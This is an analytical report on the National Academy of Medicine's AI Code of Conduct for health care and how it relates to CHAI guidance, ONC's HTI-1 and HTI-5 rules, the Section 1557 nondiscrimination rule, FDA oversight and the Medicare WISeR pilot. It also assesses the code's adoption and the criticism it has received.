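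### The "vital few" priority actions

The authors chose actions that they expected to set off further change. They also drew on behavioral economics, the study of how incentives and default options affect people's choices, to make good practice easier and more rewarding. They call the result the "vital few", although the summary table has 16 actions. Adams and colleagues set no deadlines or budgets for them. The most consequential are these:

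- **Shared metrics for bias and safety.** Researchers and federal agencies would agree on how to measure bias in data, in AI output and in the use of AI. Accreditation bodies and patient safety organizations would join them in choosing measures of AI's effect on health.
- **Help for poorer providers.** Federal agencies would offer incentives and support similar to those that spread electronic health records.
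- **Independent certification.** Federal agencies would create incentives and structures for outside evaluation, certification to the Code Commitments, and public reporting of who has been certified.

All three depend on the federal government, and the history of electronic health records suggests that they must. The Institute of Medicine published influential reports favoring these records from 1991 on, yet Adams and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of hospitals and physicians had them in 2008. A 2009 law then paid providers to adopt them and penalized those that did not.

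The same law created regional centers to help providers, mainly those treating underserved patients, install and use the records. Most providers who received this help adopted the records, and nearly half met the federal conditions for incentive payments. Adams and colleagues propose a similar program for AI. They give no figures for comparable providers who had no help, so it is hard to tell the centers' effect from that of the payments and penalties.

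### Certification and the lesson of electronic health records

The government already had a certification program for electronic health records, and the authors want to avoid repeating its mistakes. They take five lessons from work by Ratwani and colleagues (2024):

- Test products in realistic settings and on realistic data.
- Deal with the misaligned incentives of certifiers whom developers pay.
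- Require public evidence that a product meets the standard, instead of relying only on the developer's attestation, which is a formal assurance.
- Recertify products periodically.
- Keep monitoring them after sale.

Recertification and monitoring matter even more for AI because of model drift. The lesson about payment is the hardest to apply, because a certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, but somebody has to pay for the tests. The code calls for independent evaluation without saying who would fund it.

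It is also unclear what a certifier would check. Adams and colleagues offer the code only as a "reference point", because they think people support what they help create and each organization should work out its own values. Yet their priority actions include certification to the commitments. A certifier would have no common text to apply if every hospital had its own version, and requiring them all to meet the same text would make the code more than a reference point.

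Organizations could word their policies as they like and still be certified against detailed requirements derived from the code's commitments. For "Monitor Performance", a certifier could check whether a hospital measures errors for each group of patients and whether anyone acts on the results. For "Advance Humanity", someone would first have to decide what counts as evidence of human connection. The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine calls for standards that would fill this gap but doesn't draft any, so organizations can't yet be certified against the code as published.

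### Generative AI

The lifecycle chapter covers predictive and generative AI together without discussing how they differ. Adams and colleagues discuss the differences in the background chapter, where they write that large language models bring new classes of risk to medical software. Unlike a predictive model, a language model may give different answers to the same input, and its false statements can be difficult to tell from true ones. The quality of its answers can also vary over time. Bias can come from the internet text used in training and from the people who rate the model's answers. Patients may trust a chatbot too much because of its humanlike manner.

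These tools are also easy to get. A physician can summarize notes or write an insurance appeal on a phone, using a chatbot the hospital has never assessed. This is a problem for the whole lifecycle, which assumes that an organization chooses, tests and monitors each tool.

Adams and colleagues describe a proposal by Blumenthal and Patel (2024) to treat clinical applications of generative AI as "a new type of clinical intelligence" instead of as devices. Regulators would handle them much as they handle clinicians, with training, tests, supervision, retraining and regular reports on quality. This approach is attractive because a general-purpose model, like a doctor, does too many different things for anyone to test each one in advance.

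The comparison is limited because a fault in a widely used model can affect patients in many hospitals on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's own patients. Supervision also requires someone to read the work, and the proposal itself expresses doubt that clinicians can keep doing so. It would be stronger with automated checks and frequent sample audits than with a supervising physician alone.

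### The NAM's separate review of generative AI

The NAM covered the subject at more length in another special publication, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025). Korsen's news release, *Capturing the Potential of Generative AI's Use in Health and Medicine* (2025), had appeared by April 10, 2025, about a month before the final code. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist at Washington University, chaired the group that wrote the publication. The Doris Duke Foundation and the Moore Foundation paid for the work. Like the code, it is not a formal NAM consensus position.

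The review grew out of a workshop on October 25, 2023, and a meeting with federal agencies the next day. The authors added later studies but describe no systematic search for evidence. The National Academy of Medicine concedes that evidence of real-world effects "remains limited", and the early results were mixed:

- Clinicians took about seven minutes to summarize a patient's chart. A language model was faster, and clinicians preferred its summaries more than half the time.
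- Clinicians and patients at the Permanente Medical Group liked software that turns a recorded visit into a draft note, and the group linked it to less time spent on documentation. A study at Atrium Health found no overall difference in its measures of record use or finances.
- Nurses at the Mayo Clinic saved about 30 seconds per patient message with AI drafts. At the University of California, San Diego, the drafts eased physicians' mental load, but reading time rose and replies became longer.

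The National Academy of Medicine also found no empirical evidence that generative AI had improved health equity, though it listed several ways the technology might do so.

The review sorts uses by how soon they might be ready, with riskier uses later. Patient education and summaries of records come first, then precision medicine and billing codes, and finally virtual health assistants that assess symptoms. But Adams and colleagues report that ChatGPT had more than 180 million users by February 2024, many of whom may already have been asking it for medical advice.

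The National Academy of Medicine says hospitals can't simply reuse their methods for monitoring predictive AI to monitor generative AI. Hospitals can score a prediction against what happened to the patient, but someone has to judge whether a generated note is accurate, relevant and coherent, and bias may appear in its tone or in what it emphasizes. The Academy recommends testing each system on local patients and with local software. It cites a safety test for electronic health records that more than 3,000 hospitals use every year, which suggests that local testing is feasible on a national scale.

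The review is clearer than the code about who is accountable for what. It divides the work on generative AI into seven phases and names one accountable party for each. Health professionals and health systems are accountable for choosing problems, evaluating models, putting them into use and monitoring them. Developers are accountable for data and for building the model, and regulators for standards. The review presents this as the current division but objects to it, arguing that developers should share more of the burden because clinicians may burn out and poorer hospitals can give their staff less support.

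## How the code relates to industry standards and federal rules, and how it was received

Adams and colleagues expected the code to work alongside other forms of governance. Their 2025 report uses a five-step scale, adapted from Mills and colleagues (2023), that runs from the most conceptual form of governance to the most enforceable. A table in the report adds examples from US health care.

| Step | US example |
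|---|---|
| Principles | The ten Code Principles |
| Frameworks | The code as a whole, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Voluntary guidelines | Technical guides from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) |
| Standards and certifications | Federal certification of electronic health record software |
| Laws and policies | The ban on discriminatory decision tools, and the FDA's rules for medical devices |

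The code belongs on the first two steps of the scale, where nobody checks compliance. It calls principles and commitments a "governance starting point" and says that organizations will also need accountability frameworks, standards and policies. Its influence therefore depends heavily on what other bodies do at the later steps, where the federal government has withdrawn some rules since May 2025.

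### The division of work with CHAI

On its project page, the National Academy of Medicine (NAM) says it will not write implementation guidance on subjects that federal agencies or other coalitions already cover, and gives the Coalition for Health AI's (CHAI) *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* as an example. The NAM would supply the shared values, and CHAI would help hospitals apply the code by supplying implementation guides and "assurance labs" that test AI products. The two projects were also supposed to inform each other.

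CHAI's most important step since then has been working with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 the two published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance on seven subjects: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. These overlap a good deal with the code, but a hospital manager could more easily turn the guidance into a work plan.

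Safety reporting shows how the code and the joint guidance differ. Commitment 5 of the code asks organizations to share their monitoring methods and findings "openly and comprehensibly", and Sage Bionetworks had asked in 2024 what "openly" meant in practice. The joint guidance recommends voluntary, blinded reports of AI-related safety events, which other hospitals can learn from without knowing where the event happened. This is less open than the code's wording suggests, but hospitals that fear lawsuits are more likely to report this way.

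The guidance is also voluntary. The Joint Commission could give it much more force by requiring hospitals to follow it for accreditation, which few can do without. The partners instead announced more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

### Transparency rules for certified software

The closest federal counterpart to the code's transparency principle was HTI-1, a rule from ONC (then called ASTP/ONC), the office that certifies health record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. The certification program is voluntary, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so vendors have a strong reason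 to seek certification.

HTI-1 applied to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of this software, such as a sepsis alert. Developers had to comply from December 31, 2024, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. They had to manage the tools' risks and show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule's repeal, lists what the card covered: who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, underlying data, performance, and monitoring plan. The code's principle calls for "understandable information" about much the same things but doesn't list any items, so a developer could satisfy it with far less.

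These requirements will have lasted almost exactly two years. On October 26, 2026, ONC released a new rule, HTI-5, that removes both the model card and the duty to manage risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditing office, says the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on January 1, 2027. The old requirements therefore remain in force in early December, though developers have little reason to invest in meeting them.

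ONC abandoned more than half of the removals it had planned for the certification program but still removed the AI provisions, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed this. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the original proposal to eliminate 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revise seven. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule eliminates 14 and revises seven.

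ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts ONC's expected savings at $108.1 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost.

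The people who decide whether to buy the tool and whether to keep it need the card, as some commenters told ONC. Clinicians probably won't read it during care, since a nurse on a night shift has no time to read a validation study before answering an alert, but this mostly doesn't affect the card's usefulness to those buyers. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal possible bias, for instance by describing the patients whose data trained the tool. Under the code, patients' advocates are supposed to call for the same kind of label.

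From December 28, a hospital will get this information only if its contract requires it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that but a rural clinic probably can't, which makes it harder to close the gap between rich and poor providers that worried the NAM in 2019. The repealed list is still useful as a checklist, and it gives hospitals a better starting point for honoring the code's transparency principle than the principle itself.

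### The ban on discriminatory decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this to tools that support decisions about patients' care, whether or not they use AI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* sets out three duties for hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations:

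- They must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find out which of their tools use variables that measure these traits.
- They must mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The code's second commitment, "Ensure Equity", has the same aim as the regulation, but a patient can file a complaint with HHS under the regulation. The government's demands are still modest. According to the law firm Crowell in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, HHS declined to prescribe specific ways of reducing risk and judges each alleged violation individually, taking into account the organization's size and resources. Adams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the procedures for complying "still require substantial development".

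The duty to search for risky tools also does not cover racial bias in tools that do not use race as an input. In a 2019 study that Adams and colleagues cite, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such algorithm. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, and underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. The general ban can still cover such a tool, but a hospital that only checked whether tools used race as an input would not find it.

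This section of the rule is still in effect. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on decision tools is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rest of the rule.

It is less certain how vigorously HHS will do so. The American College of Radiology had already warned that HHS's intentions were unclear after the department reorganized and took several compliance resources offline. Then, on July 23, 2026, HHS announced the end of "disparate-impact liability," under which a practice could be illegal because of its unequal effects, whatever its purpose. The change applies to the department's rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers discrimination based on race, color and national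 origin. HHS will now act under Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

This matters for AI because racial bias in algorithms is rarely intended. It usually comes from data or from a poorly chosen target, as in the Obermeyer case. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, written for providers of services to older people, points out that the change affects only Title VI. The regulation on decision tools therefore stands as written. But Adams and colleagues expected the government to enforce it through existing laws including Title VI, and HHS will probably be reluctant to pursue unintended racial bias under one law after giving it up under another. Disability is a partial exception, because biased tools may also violate separate disability laws, according to an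 earlier HHS letter on AI.

Repealing the model cards makes the remaining duties harder to carry out. Crowell describes the nondiscrimination rule and HTI-1 as working together, with developers disclosing what was in a tool and hospitals using that information to look for discrimination. ONC now cites the nondiscrimination rule as a reason model cards are unnecessary, but the hospitals that must obey this rule are losing their best source of information for complying with it.

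### FDA oversight of AI devices

The FDA still regulates AI products that count as medical devices, such as the eye-screening software IDx-DR, but it does not review many of the tools in health records. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a device if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA also said in revised guidance that it would not enforce device requirements for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

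The exemption makes sense for a tool that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline. It is harder to defend for a model with hundreds of inputs, especially when the doctor's hospital can't find out how the developer tested the model. As Nonalgorithmic observes, the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard for many of these tools once HTI-5 takes effect. That rule deals with unfair treatment, so it does not address a sepsis alert that misses the same share of cases in every group of patients.

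### What this means for the priority actions

The 2025 report gave federal agencies a large role in its most important priority actions, which include shared metrics, help for poorer providers and incentives for independent certification. None of the three rules would have accomplished these. HTI-1 came closest, because it gave developers a common format for reporting performance and linked that format to an existing certification program. An agency that wanted to certify AI tools against the Code Commitments could have built on HTI-1, but would now have to start again.

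ONC could restore such requirements later, because the certification program continues. But it wants to "reset" the program's scope and base future requirements on standard connections that let software exchange health data, which it expects to encourage new AI products. This approach may well help with the code's sixth commitment, on innovation, but it does little for the fifth, on monitoring.

In June 2026, HHS officials summarized the responses to a broad request for information on AI. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector wanted the department to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support governance and implementation, and help evaluate tools. Adams and colleagues had asked for similar federal help a year earlier. The responses also suggest that organizations did not think the code, CHAI's guides and their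 own policies were enough.

Federal practice can be far from the code's recommendations, as it is in Medicare. The 2025 report suggested that CMS could stop health plans from using AI to deny coverage in harmful ways. CMS has since started a pilot, WISeR, in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments in six states. Part of the companies' pay comes from savings on denied care. Nonalgorithmic describes records, obtained through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showing that CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months. The problems included late decisions and apparently wrong denials. CMS did not announce the demands.

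In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. These figures don't prove that the software was faulty, since it may have been designed to pass every doubtful case to a person. Organizations that follow commitment 5 would publish such figures, but it took a lawsuit to get these from the government.

With less federal regulation, states may be the main source of new legal duties. Adams and colleagues count AI bills in 48 states and Puerto Rico in 2025, with laws or resolutions passed in 26 states. They regard this as a complication, because a company that sells nationally may have to satisfy many different rules.

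### Adoption

The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) chose the steering committee's members partly for their ability to get the code adopted, but there is little public sign that they have done so. On its project page, the NAM calls the code a "shared compass" and a "reference standard" but names no hospital, company or agency that has adopted it or compared its own policies with the code. The NAM also reports no measured effect on patients, staff or the performance of AI tools. It had planned for organizations to test and validate the published framework, but there are no test results on the page.

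Organizations may be using the code without saying so. A hospital's AI committee, for example, may have read the commitments, noticed that its policy didn't cover staff well-being, and added a paragraph. The authors wanted this sort of use, but nobody can count it without certification or a public register. The 21 authors' employers include some of the largest organizations in the field, so publishing a few comparisons between their policies and the code would have been an easy place to start.

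### Praise and criticism

Much of the praise for the code comes from the NAM, which published it. The NAM's page calls the code a "bridge between high-level principles and on-the-ground action", which describes its goal. The independent judgments of Sage Bionetworks and of Cary and colleagues are more useful, and they are favorable but qualified.

Both groups were in effect complaining that the code contains few measurable duties. The guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission is also voluntary but somewhat more specific, so this criticism applies to the NAM's code in particular. The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine argues that detailed rules age quickly and that each industry should write its own. That is a good reason to leave out technical thresholds, but a weaker reason to leave out who should do the monitoring, which changes much more slowly than the technology.

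Other objections apply to almost any voluntary code. The most serious is the lack of enforcement, and Adams and colleagues themselves give an example of how hard self-governance is when incentives are misaligned. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had helped to form, because it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Technology companies also helped write the NAM's code, so it is fair to ask why this one should do better. Adams and colleagues answer that laws and standards would follow, which was more persuasive in May 2025 than it is now.

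Another complaint is that the world already has enough AI principles. The 2025 report mentions an international database of more than 700 national AI governance initiatives from 60 countries and territories. Its sample of 14 international efforts since 2019 includes eight sets of principles and one binding regulation, the European Union's AI Act. The NAM replies that it set out to harmonize existing guidance, which should reduce confusion. The code would do so if other organizations replaced their principles with the NAM's or at least showed how the two correspond, but otherwise it gives hospitals another document to read.

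The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown that such measures help patients. ONC raised it against the model cards in its HTI-5 proposal, writing that there was "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency rules had improved care, for instance by getting rid of deficient algorithms, Healthcare Dive reports. But ONC published the proposal about a year after compliance began. Hospitals had had very little time to read the cards, drop bad tools and publish the results, so the lack of evidence was a better reason for a study than for repeal.

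The same objection applies more strongly to the code, because its requirements are vaguer and nobody knows who follows them. Adams and colleagues ask for evidence on the benefits, risks and costs of AI in clinical settings, and one of their priority actions is to agree on measures of AI's effect on health. These would show whether a particular AI tool helps patients. To find out whether the code helps, someone would also have to compare organizations that follow it with similar ones that don't, and the priority actions do not include such a study.

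### After December 2025

The three-year project was due to end in December 2025, the same month ONC published its proposal to drop the model cards. The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) wrote that it expected further projects might "spawn from this work", but its project page lists none. The NAM promised in 2023 that the framework would stay open to testing and improvement, but the page has no information on who would revise the code. CHAI and the Joint Commission are continuing related work under their own names and with their own guidance.
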